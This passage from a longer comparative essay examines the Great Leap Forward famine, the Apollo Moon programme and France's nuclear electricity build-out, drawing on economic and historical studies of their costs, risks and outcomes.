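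False reporting is hard to reverse once quotas depend on it. An official who had claimed a record harvest could not ask for relief without admitting fraud, and each grain delivery he forced from hungry villages seemed to confirm his claim.

The leaders had one good chance to stop. They had begun to moderate their policies in early 1959, and in July and August they met at the mountain resort of Lushan to review the campaign. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, openly criticised it. Mao treated this as an attack on himself, dismissed Peng and started a purge that punished more than 3 million party members. Officials learned again that honesty was dangerous, and the campaign regained its force.

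This was fatal because Lushan came about three months before the state's grain collection around November, which did the most harm. Deaths peaked the following spring. The leaders already knew their figures were wrong, having cut their estimate of the 1958 harvest by a third that August, but they still increased the levy. They did not use Lushan to stop the campaign because the decision was Mao's, and he had the most to lose by stopping.

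The government began to respond systematically to the famine only in the summer of 1960, when it started sending workers back to their villages. In 1961 it released grain from its reserves and imported more, which ended the worst of the starvation. Steel output, which had officially more than tripled between 1957 and 1960, fell almost to its 1957 level in 1961. Mao had once expected China to make 700 million tonnes a year by the mid-1970s, according to Project Syndicate's *China's Excess Capacity Nightmare* (2009). In the mid-1970s it was making about 25 million, more than Britain had made in 1957.

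### Why the harvest collapsed

The weather was bad in 1959 and 1960, and for years the Chinese government blamed it for the poor harvests, but equally bad weather in the past had cut the national harvest far less. An and colleagues modeled another possible explanation, in which food is an investment in the next harvest because hungry people cannot work as hard.

In their simulation, a planner expects collective farming to raise productivity by 40 percent, but it lowers productivity by 5 percent. In the first year the planner moves workers into industry and takes more grain from the remaining farmers. A year later the planner learns the truth and sends the workers back, but the harvest falls even further because the farmers have been underfed. If the planner takes another year to change course, which is roughly the delay the purge at Lushan caused, the collapse is deeper and lasts longer.

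They then tested the idea on provincial records from 1954 to 1977, estimating how each province's harvest responded to its workers, land, machinery and weather, and to the grain that farmers had kept to eat. Two of the three economists published the final version as Li and Yang (2005), *The great leap forward*. They attribute 61 percent of the fall in output to two policies combined, diverting resources from farming and procuring too much grain. In the 2001 draft, the combined figure was about 80 percent, with 51.7 percent due to procurement and 28.6 percent to diverted resources. Weather accounted for about another 16 percent. Because the combined figure changed so much, the draft's split is a rough guide at best, but both versions attribute most of the collapse to the government's choices.

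### Why the better farming areas starved

A smaller harvest need not have killed so many people. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015), Meng, Qian and Yared calculated that the grain left in the countryside after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest provided an average of about 2,330 calories per person per day. They estimated that the rural population needed about 800 per person per day to stay alive, and 1,870 for heavy work and healthy children.

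The survival figure looks low, and some of the grain had to go for seed and animals. But the argument does not depend on that figure, because the average was also above the higher standard. An and colleagues' lower figure of 193 kilograms a person, or about 1,900 calories a day, still just meets that standard. Starvation on this scale therefore means that some areas had far less than the average.

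In most famines, the areas that grow the least food suffer most, but in China's famine death rates were higher in the provinces that produced more grain per person. Meng and colleagues ruled out false harvest reports as the cause of this pattern by estimating each province's production from weather, soil and other data that officials had no reason to falsify. They found the same pattern among counties, using the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine years had survived.

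Their explanation is that the state set each area's quota in advance, from past harvests, and took a larger share from the more productive ones. A made-up example shows the effect. The government wants to leave 100 units of grain for each person:

| | Rich area | Poor area |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 200 | 120 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 20 percent lower | 160 | 96 |
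| Left to eat | 60 | 76 |

The rich area still grows far more food, but it ends up with less. If people begin to die below 65 units, only the rich area starves, although an equal division would have left everyone with 68.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, though they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. They also cite a study by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to the political radicalism of provincial leaders, who took more grain than they had to.

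### How many people died

Researchers' estimates of the death toll of the Great Leap Forward range from under 4 million to 55 million. The most cited estimates include 16.5 million by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and at least 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter.

Nobody counted the famine's victims, so demographers estimate how many people would have died if those years had been normal and subtract that from the number who did die. Both numbers are uncertain. Many deaths went unregistered, and the more of them researchers assume for the famine years, the higher their toll. Assuming that officials also missed many deaths before 1958 raises the estimated normal death rate and lowers the toll. Estimates also differ because some studies count only 1959 to 1961, while others start in 1958 or continue to 1962 or 1963.

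Dikötter used local party archives and also counted deaths from overwork and violence. Critics object that he generalised from scattered documents and that population data by age do not support such a high total. A few Chinese authors give the lowest estimates, arguing that millions of the people counted as missing had moved between city and country and dropped off the registers. Even Coale's figure would make this one of the worst famines in history.

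### Was it the commitment or the dictatorship?

People who distrust all-in commitments can cite the Great Leap as the clearest warning against them. The usual reply is that the famine happened because a dictator punished bad news, so a country with elections and a free press can learn little from it. Comparisons over time, between provinces and between countries help to separate the effects of the commitment from those of the dictatorship.

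The same party ruled China before 1958 and after 1961, and it collected grain in much the same way. Later harvests sometimes fell by 5 to 10 percent per person, and no famine followed. By 1965 the state was taking only about 10 percent of the crop, down from nearly 30 percent in 1960. Dictatorship alone therefore did not produce a famine, and the push for industry was an essential part of what went wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the harvest fell further in 1959, and by the time of the later declines the government had begun to import grain and allow private plots.

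The differences between provinces point more towards politics. All were under the same national campaign, but about 18 percent of the population died in Anhui, whose leader zealously supported the Leap and had a deputy purged for raising reports of famine. Leaders in neighbouring Jiangxi quietly avoided carrying out parts of the programme, and the damage there was much smaller. Local politics clearly mattered, but Jiangxi's leaders protected people mainly by committing less to the programme, so the contrast gives some support to both explanations.

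The closest foreign parallel is the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016) traces both disasters to the same strategy of rapid industrialisation at the countryside's expense. Stalin, like Mao, drew back at the first crisis and then pressed on again, according to *Stalin's and Mao's Famines*. Since both countries were dictatorships making an all-in commitment, comparing them cannot show whether the dictatorship or the commitment did the harm. That would take a poor democracy that tried the same thing, and the comparison lacks one. The United States devoted about as large a share of its economy to the Second World War without a famine, but it was far richer to begin with.

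The quota system that Meng and colleagues describe is a warning for democracies too, because it could not adjust when the harvest fell short and so could have killed people even if every official had told the truth. But a free press would probably have shortened the disaster. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that democracies with a free press avoid famines because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear the voters. In China, people were starving in large numbers by the winter of 1959, and the government did not act until the following summer.

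The political scientist James Scott offers a way to combine the two explanations in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how large plans to improve society go wrong. Scott argues that the worst disasters happen only when four conditions occur together. The state reduces society to simple categories that officials can count and manage. Its leaders are very confident that science and planning can redesign people's lives. The state is authoritarian enough to force the plan through, and society is too weak to resist. The first two conditions produce a bad plan, and the last two stop anyone from correcting it.

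Scott also stresses practical knowledge, which people gain by doing a job in one place for years and cannot easily write down. The furnaces fit this well, since the campaign ignored skilled operators' ability to judge a furnace by its sound and colour. His account of state simplification fits less well. The planners he describes usually work from crude but real information, such as maps and land registers, whereas the Chinese leaders relied on reports of harvests that did not exist.

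This evidence suggests that the mistake was so large because of the commitment to one goal, and went on for so long because China was a dictatorship. Most of the deaths came after Lushan, when the leaders had reason to doubt their figures, so continuing the campaign probably caused more deaths than starting it. A free press and independent statistics give a country much better protection, but only against mistakes that outsiders can see. American voters, for example, could not read the advisers' 1949 report against the hydrogen bomb, because it was secret.

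## The Apollo programme, 1961 to 1972

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews landed by December 1972. Anyone with a television could check whether Apollo had worked, whereas Chinese officials had been able to invent steel and grain figures. Apollo met its goal on time and at roughly the cost its managers had expected. By the first landing, the government had been cutting the space budget for three years.

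### A contest the United States could win

Kennedy did not take office intending to go to the Moon. In early 1961 he approved only a modest increase in funding for large rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*. NASA was planning a landing between 1970 and 1975. On 12 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Kennedy discussed a Moon landing with James Webb, the head of NASA, and put off a decision when he heard it would cost more than $20 billion. The following week, Cuban forces defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs.

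On 20 April, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". None of the memo's five questions was about science or practical use. Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 for Germany and now ran NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, went through the options in a letter, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961):

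| Goal | American chance of being first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory in orbit with a crew | Not good | The Soviet Union could launch one that year, the United States not before 1964 |
| A radio transmitter landed gently on the Moon | "Sporting" | The Soviet Union already had a big enough rocket |
| A crew sent around the Moon | "Sporting" | The Soviet Union might send one man in 1962 or 1963 if it accepted more danger |
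| A crew landed on the Moon and brought back | "Excellent" | It needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had flown |

The Soviet lead came from having a bigger rocket. Both countries would need a new one for a landing, so the lead would matter much less. Von Braun had an interest in this answer, since he would build the rocket. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, was more guarded. His *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* gave the United States "a chance" of landing first, perhaps in 1967. Aiming for that date would raise the ten-year cost of the whole space programme from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion, largely because the country would be paying for the same work sooner.

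Johnson made the political case in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), arguing that other countries would side with whichever power they expected to lead the world, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. He and Dryden also recommended communications and weather satellites, in which the United States was already ahead. The satellites would clearly be more useful than a Moon landing but less dramatic, and Kennedy had asked for something dramatic. Von Braun wanted as few goals as possible and proposed deliberately putting the rest of the space programme on the "back burner".

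The sociologist Amitai Etzioni complained in 1964 that no peacetime decision of such importance had rested on so little research. The historian Logsdon replies that most of the people who planned human spaceflight in the 1950s already thought a Moon landing was the best goal for it. That is a good defence of choosing the Moon, but it doesn't show that sending people into space was worth the money, which was what Etzioni doubted.

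In his speech to Congress, Kennedy asked for an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years, according to the JFK Library (2020). The United States had by then launched one astronaut, Alan Shepard, on a 15-minute flight. An early draft of the speech promised a landing in 1967, but NASA's managers persuaded the White House to say "before this decade is out", which gave them two more years. By a well-known account, NASA's administrator, James Webb, also left a margin on cost by roughly doubling his engineers' estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion. Apollo cost $25.4 billion on the higher of NASA's two counts, so the doubled estimate was fairly accurate, while the original would have led to an overrun typical of large projects.

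### How the goal shaped the engineering

Webb wanted broad leadership in space, with the landing as one of several priorities. At a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told him that everything NASA did should serve to reach the Moon before the Russians, and added, "I'm not that interested in space." Engineers could therefore judge any design simply by whether it would get a man to the Moon and back by the end of 1969.

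NASA considered three ways to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. An enormous new rocket could send one large craft straight to the surface and back. Several smaller rockets could meet in Earth orbit, where crews would assemble or refuel the same large craft. Or one rocket could send two joined craft into orbit around the Moon, where two astronauts would land in the smaller craft and then return to a third astronaut in the larger one. Many engineers disliked this last plan, known as lunar-orbit rendezvous, because nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together and astronauts who failed to do so at the Moon would die there.

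John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, thought lunar-orbit rendezvous was the only practical way to meet the deadline. NASA's *Enchanted Rendezvous* includes the letters he wrote in May and November 1961 to Robert Seamans, the agency's third-ranking official, bypassing his own superiors. He argued that the method would save weight. Taking one tonne from lunar orbit down to the surface and back up uses at least two and a half tonnes of propellant. The heat shield, the parachutes and the fuel for the trip home could all stay in orbit, which made the load light enough for a single Saturn V, a rocket NASA was already planning.

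Von Braun had preferred the meeting in Earth orbit, but he switched to Houbolt's plan in June 1962 because he thought it had the best chance of beating the deadline. NASA announced the decision in July. It had compared the alternatives mostly on paper and dropped them before they became expensive, much as Richard Nelson had recommended the year before. But assembling craft in Earth orbit would have given the country experience and equipment for space stations or longer journeys, whereas the lunar lander was useful only for landing on the Moon.

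By September 1963 the programme was badly behind. Two NASA officials told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that the chance of landing by the end of the decade was about one in ten. Rocket engineers usually flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top and added the live ones over several flights. In October Mueller ordered the first Saturn V to fly with all three stages working and a spacecraft on top. Von Braun's team thought this was reckless. Mueller thought separate flights would use up rockets and years while revealing little about how the parts worked together.

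His plan depended on thorough ground testing, in which NASA fired every stage before it flew. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two engines and failed to restart its third stage. Engineers traced the faults, and NASA put a crew on the next Saturn V. That flight, Apollo 8, went around the Moon in December 1968. NASA had originally planned to test the lander in Earth orbit, but the lander was late and the CIA had warned that a Soviet crew might soon fly around the Moon.

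### The risks

The only deaths in an Apollo spacecraft occurred on 27 January 1967, when a fire in the cabin killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the ground at Cape Kennedy. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which nylon and many other materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket was unfuelled. Its review board could not identify the exact spark, but criticised the vulnerable wiring, the amount of flammable material and the lack of a quick way out.

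NASA flew no crew for 21 months after the fire. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, improved the wiring and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Several of them later said that without this pause they would probably have lost a crew in space. NASA could pause partly because the deadline was 1969. If the promise had been to land in 1967, NASA would have had to choose between making the repairs and meeting the deadline.

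In April 1970, two days into Apollo 13's flight to the Moon, an oxygen tank exploded and the main craft lost its oxygen and power. Switches in the tank's heater could not handle the voltage of the equipment at the launch site. When workers ran the heater for hours to empty the tank before the flight, the switches failed and the heat damaged the insulation on the wires inside. A spark later set off the explosion. The crew survived by moving into the lander, a second spacecraft they had because of Houbolt's plan. It was designed to support two men for about two days but kept three alive for almost four. The same explosion on Apollo 8, which carried no lander, would have killed the crew.

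NASA officially aimed for a 90 percent chance of success for each mission and a 99.9 percent chance that the crew would survive. Early in the programme, General Electric put the chance of a successful landing and return at less than 5 percent. According to later accounts, the head of NASA stopped the calculations because he feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm if they became public. People close to the flights gave odds in private. When the wife of Apollo 8's commander asked Chris Kraft, who ran flight operations, about her husband's chances of coming home, Kraft suggested fifty-fifty. Armstrong thought his crew had a 90 percent chance of returning and an even chance of landing on the Moon.

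Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and all nine crews that flew to the Moon came back. This record suggests that the General Electric figure was much too pessimistic, but it is weaker evidence about Armstrong's. If each crew had a one in ten chance of dying, there would still have been a 39 percent chance that all nine returned. A country that repeated Apollo with the same equipment might well lose a crew.

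### The Soviet programme

Arms Control Wonk's *The Moon Race* (2012) compares Apollo to the wartime race for the atomic bomb, because in both cases the United States mobilised huge resources against an opponent that failed to compete. That fairly describes the German bomb programme but understates the Soviet effort to reach the Moon. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that it had taken part, but it had built a lander, trained cosmonauts to fly it and launched its giant N1 rocket four times.

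The Soviet leadership did not approve a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and even then it let rival design bureaus pursue separate programmes. Sergei Korolev, who had launched Gagarin, was to land a man with the N1 rocket, while Vladimir Chelomei worked on a flight around the Moon with a different rocket. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, had quarrelled with Korolev over fuels and refused to build the engines he wanted. Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines, whose rocket engines were so small that the N1's first stage needed 30 of them. Korolev died during an operation in January 1966. The bureaus went on dividing a budget smaller than NASA's long after NASA had settled on one plan.

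If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, all 30 engines on the N1's first stage will work on 74 percent of flights, compared with 95 percent for the Saturn V's five. The N1 could fly with a few engines shut down, but an engine that exploded could wreck its neighbours. Korolev's bureau did not build a stand big enough to fire the whole first stage, so all 30 engines first ran together at launch. Most of the engines could be fired only once, so engineers tested samples from each batch and flew the rest untested.

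| N1 launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire broke out in the tail, and the control system shut down the engines after about 70 seconds |
| 3 July 1969 | An engine exploded just after lift-off, and the rocket fell back and destroyed the launch pad |
| 27 June 1971 | The rocket began to roll out of control and broke up within a minute |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage exploded seconds before it was due to finish its work |

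Like Mueller, the Soviet designers flew complete rockets from the start. This worked for Mueller because his stages had already run on the ground, but the N1's designers were using launches to find faults they would have found on a test stand. By 1974 they had more rockets nearly ready and thought they had fixed the problems, but the government had little to gain from reaching the Moon second and stopped the work that year.

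### The offer of a joint mission

Kennedy had also looked for a way out of the race. In Vienna in June 1961, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go to the Moon together, but Khrushchev declined. *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Apollo had wide support in 1961 and 1962 but was not free of political problems. By 1963 the project was under attack at home. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and publicly proposed a joint expedition.

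A joint mission might have let the two governments share the cost and spared both a defeat. But it would have been hard to arrange, because space rockets and nuclear missiles used much of the same technology, and cooperation might have shown the Americans how far behind the Soviet programme was. Moscow gave no formal answer. Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country without congressional consent. Kennedy still ordered Webb on 12 November to prepare proposals, but Kennedy was killed ten days later. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father had been coming round to the idea.

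Kennedy's death made retreat harder. He could have revised his own promise, but for Johnson the landing was a commitment to a murdered president.

### After the landing

NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at $5.9 billion, or 4.4 percent of federal spending, with roughly half going to Apollo. By 1970 the agency's share was 1.9 percent, and from 1975 it stayed between about 0.75 and 1 percent for the rest of the century. Spending was bound to fall somewhat once NASA had built its launch sites and designed its rockets. But NASA had hoped to move on to a space station, a lunar base and Mars, and it never received the money for them. *Bubbles in Society* (2008) attributes this to the 1967 fire, the deficits from the Vietnam War and President Nixon's lack of enthusiasm, and reports the view that the landings themselves probably reduced public interest.

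NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968. In 1970 it cancelled three of the ten landings it had planned, although it had already paid for most of the equipment. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. Kennedy had wanted the prestige of being first, which the United States could not win again with more landings.

The public was never as keen on Apollo as people now remember. In May 1961 Gallup asked Americans whether they would spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, and 58 percent said no. Origins' *Fly Me to the Moon* dates the loss of support to when it became clear that America would win. But polls suggest that support was weak for most of the decade whenever pollsters mentioned money. Even in July 1969 only 53 percent thought the landing had been worth the cost. Approval grew after the spending ended and reached about three-quarters by 1989.

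### Did the spending make the country richer?

Supporters of large research programmes often argue that Apollo more than repaid its cost by spreading new technology through the economy. This is difficult to test, because NASA gave its contracts to strong firms that might have grown anyway. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) addresses this problem by measuring which places were suited to space work before NASA existed, without relying on NASA's own choices. Kantor and Whalley took technical terms from declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology and searched for them in American patents from before 1958. They used the results to give each industry in each county a score for "space capability".

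They then compared high-scoring places with low-scoring ones. They also compared the industries that received most of NASA's money, electronics and transport equipment, with other industries. The data cover manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. If NASA's contracts caused growth, the space industries in high-scoring places should have pulled ahead only after the race began, which is what happened.

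The American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) found that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. They hired more people and bought more machinery but did not become more productive. The gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Ordinary government spending typically adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes*.

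The 30-cent figure may be unreliable, because the 2023 draft put the same effect at $1.60. The abstract of the final version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), describes the economic effects as "only modest". Neither version found local spillovers, which Kantor attributes to Apollo mostly combining and speeding up existing technologies.

The study could still have missed large effects, because it leaves out NASA's own laboratories, universities, foreign countries and everything outside manufacturing. New knowledge may also spread across a whole country at once, which a comparison between counties would not show. Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, tried to capture these wider effects with a model of the American economy and a network of 71 million patent citations. They estimate that a dollar of space spending in the 1960s eventually added $2.20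 to output, after discounting later gains. Corrado, Cropper and Rao (2023), in *Space exploration and economic growth*, summarise earlier work on the same question, which credited the space activity of the 1960s and 1970s with raising GDP by 2.2 percent after 20 years.

Those estimates are weaker evidence about Apollo than they look. The model assumes that space inventions can raise productivity elsewhere and uses citations to measure how much, but a citation does not show that the later invention depended on the earlier one. The patents also come from an industry category that includes ordinary aircraft. Kantor and Whalley's method is more convincing, though it answers a narrower question. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much the country values completing the mission, which for Apollo was beating the Soviet Union to the Moon.

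### The Moon and the ghetto

Many Americans thought the answer was not enough. The Nation reported that civil rights campaigners picketed NASA's Houston centre during Apollo 10, demanding money for housing instead of Moon bases. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor Black families to Cape Kennedy and told Thomas Paine, by then the head of NASA, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* reports that Paine replied that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", and that NASA would cancel the launch if doing so would solve poverty.

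In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its inner cities. The usual answers were that the country lacked the will or spent its money on the wrong things. Nelson accepted that politics and organisation mattered, but thought that in many cases nobody knew what would work. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts the great advances against disease with the limited progress in educating children.

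Money explains some of the difference, as does the strength of the science behind each field. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, also stresses how easily people can learn from experiments. An engine that runs on a test stand will probably run in flight, and engineers can build another just like it, but a teaching method that succeeds in one school may fail in the next because so much depends on the teacher and the children. Unlike the Moon, cities also have residents, who disagree about what they want, and improving a neighbourhood for some of them can push others out.

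Politicians still call for moonshots against cancer and climate change, and more recently in AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* explains that the economist Mariana Mazzucato treats Apollo as a model for social goals such as reducing inequality, mainly because it shows what a capable government can organise. Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth* objects that Apollo had a limited objective and few determined enemies, while any serious attempt to reduce inequality would have many. Mazzucato is right that governments can learn from how NASA managed its contractors and tested their work. But NASA was its own customer, whereas a better way of heating homes or teaching children to read helps only if millions of people adopt it.

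## France's switch to nuclear electricity from 1974

In March 1974 the French government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. By 2000 France had 58 large new reactors, which supplied close to 80 percent of its electricity. France still depends on these reactors, whereas Apollo's equipment went to museums after the space race. The reactors also had a design fault that nobody found until 2021.

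### The oil shock and the Messmer plan

France had little oil or gas, its coal mines were in decline, and in 1973 it imported about three-quarters of its energy. That October, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their exports, and within months the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer responded with a plan to order 13 gigawatts (GW) of reactors within two years, equivalent to about 13 large reactors. France then had about 3 GW of nuclear capacity.

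The oil crisis gave political force to a plan that largely existed already. Grubler (2009) reports in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that officials had already agreed on a huge expansion and settled a long quarrel about which reactor to build. France's atomic energy commission wanted to keep the gas-cooled type it had developed. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, preferred the American pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. Around 1970 the government sided with EDF, and the French firm Framatome built the reactors under licence from the American company Westinghouse. EDF also ordered two reactors of a rival American design but had dropped them by 1976. France had therefore pursued more than one reactor design and chosen between them before most of the spending began.

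A pressurised-water reactor had been running in the Ardennes since 1967, and French engineers had 20 years' experience with other types, as the historians Mangeon and Roger explain in *A New Nuclear Plan for France*. The country mainly needed factories, trained staff and money, which made the goal much easier than building an atomic bomb or landing on the Moon.

### One customer, one design

EDF was the only buyer and managed the construction itself, using thousands of its own engineers. It ordered reactors in batches and kept the design fixed within each batch. EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that when an engineer had a clever improvement, the company filed it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors.

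Few people took part in the decisions. Most senior officials came from a few elite engineering schools and moved between the ministry, EDF and the atomic energy commission. An advisory commission of such officials made the main choices, which the government then endorsed. A pamphlet by the left-wing party PSU (1977) complained of a "forced march" to all-nuclear power.

Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the programme. A protester died at Creys-Malville in 1977, and opponents attacked the home of EDF's chief executive. The opposition stopped the plants planned for Plogoff and Le Pellerin but not the programme. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 promising to halt new orders until after a national debate and a referendum. After he won, parliament debated for two days and the policy hardly changed, though the government cut the orders for 1982 and 1983 from nine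 reactors to six.

### How much did costs rise?

Planners expected reactors to get cheaper as EDF built more of them, but *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) estimated that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, was about 2.5 times higher by the end of the programme, or nearly three times higher with the last four reactors included. Grubler called this "negative learning by doing". EDF had not published what each reactor cost, so Grubler estimated it from the company's total spending each year. The model, described in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012), divided each year's spending among the reactors then under construction, based on their building dates and a typical pattern of spending.

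In January 2012 France's national audit office published EDF's own construction costs for every pair of reactors, in the Cour des comptes' *Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (2012). The last two columns below compare each series with the first, using the two sets of figures:

| Series | Reactors | Built | Average months to build | Cost per kilowatt, Grubler | Cost per kilowatt, Cour des comptes |
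|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW, CP0 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 900 MW, CP1 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 900 MW, CP2 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,300 MW, P4 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,300 MW, P'4 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,450 MW, N4 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 1.6 |

The two sets of cost figures agree closely for the first 42 reactors and differ only for the last 16. By then EDF was building few reactors and had stretched out the work, so an error in dividing a year's spending among them had a larger effect on each one's estimated cost. In Grubler's model, the last reactor, Civaux 2, cost about four times as much as the first series, though with a wide margin of error. The Civaux pair cost less than one and a half times as much according to EDF's accounts.

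The choice of reactors to compare matters almost as much. *The costs of the nuclear power sector* (2012), an English summary by the Cour des comptes, the French audit office, puts the cost of the first pair, at Fessenheim, at €1.07 million per megawatt in 2010 money, including engineering. Of the last two pairs, Chooz cost €2.06 million per megawatt and Civaux €1.37 million. Costs therefore rose by 93 percent or 28 percent, depending on which pair counts as the end of the programme. This is why two papers with an author in common seem to disagree. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compares Fessenheim with Civaux, leaves out engineering, and reports a rise of about 1.5 times. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares a cheap early pair with Chooz and finds that costs more than doubled. On either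 measure, France did far better than the United States, where the most expensive reactor cost 14 times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest.

The audit office blamed the increase largely on stricter safety rules. Grubler thought safety had played a small part and that the main causes were larger reactors and the decision to replace Westinghouse's proven design with a French one. The French figures alone cannot settle this, because the reactors became larger, slower to build and safer at about the same time.

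Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel therefore added American reactors to the comparison. They found that the second reactor of a given model cost about 12 percent less than the first if the same firm managed the construction of both. Building fewer models at once also shortened construction times and so reduced costs. But experience with one model did not make the next one cheaper. In *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors*, Berthélemy later argued that French costs would have risen faster without standard designs.

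The audit office's figures are the better evidence, since they record what EDF spent. They show that costs rose moderately and that EDF lost part of the benefit of standard designs by changing them. The electricity was still fairly cheap, costing between €33 and €50 per megawatt-hour to produce in 2010, depending on how the auditors counted the capital.

### Too much electricity

In 1973, official forecasters expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000. It actually used 300 and 430. EDF had at first expected demand to reach 1,000 TWh by 2000, which it planned to supply with 80 pressurised-water reactors and 20 fast breeders, which make new fuel as they run. France built one large breeder, Superphénix, which had a major leak of liquid sodium in 1987 and shut permanently at the end of 1996.

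Higher oil prices had slowed the growth in demand, but EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year through the late 1970s and borrowed heavily to pay for them. Its debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980, when it was nearly twice the company's annual sales, and reached about 230 billion by the end of the 1980s.

A reactor costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is running, so EDF looked for customers. It promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes. It also sold about 77 TWh a year abroad, roughly the output of 11 of its reactors. But people use electric heating most on cold evenings, and reactors are cheapest to run at a steady rate, so EDF's engineers learned to turn the reactors up and down with demand, which left some capacity unused.

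The programme was a mild case of succeeding too well. France overshot its target but could absorb the surplus through exports, heating and years of debt. Institut Avant-garde's *PPE3* (2026), a French policy paper, also cautions against giving EDF's sales campaign too much credit for the growth in demand. By the early 1990s France was only slightly more electrified than Germany or Britain, where demand had grown in much the same way. The programme did not free France from oil and gas either. Electricity supplied only about 20 percent of the energy consumers used in 1990, and fossil fuel use had levelled off but hardly fallen.

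### The same crack in many reactors

A fleet of similar reactors is easier to maintain, but one fault can disable many of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose each of 56 reactors has a 5 percent chance of being shut down by a fault at any given moment. If the faults are independent, the chance that 12 or more reactors are shut down together is about one in 60,000. If the reactors share a faulty part, the chance of losing that many at once is the chance that someone discovers the fault.

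The Cour des comptes had warned in 2012 that the uniformity of the fleet could have this effect. A smaller case occurred in 2016, when the nuclear regulator ordered checks on a dozen reactors because steel in their steam generators might contain too much carbon.

In late 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of Civaux 1, EDF found cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks in contact with hot water. EDF shut all four N4 reactors, then found similar cracks at Penly 1, which has a different design, the P'4. By the summer of 2022 it had shut 12 reactors because of known or suspected corrosion. Others were closed for maintenance, some of which the Covid pandemic had delayed. At the end of August, 32 of the country's 56 reactors were shut.

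| Year | Nuclear output (TWh) | Net electricity exports (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | 43 |
| 2022 | 279 | −16 |
| 2023 | 320 | 50 |
| 2024 | 362 | 89 |
| 2025 | 373 | 92 |

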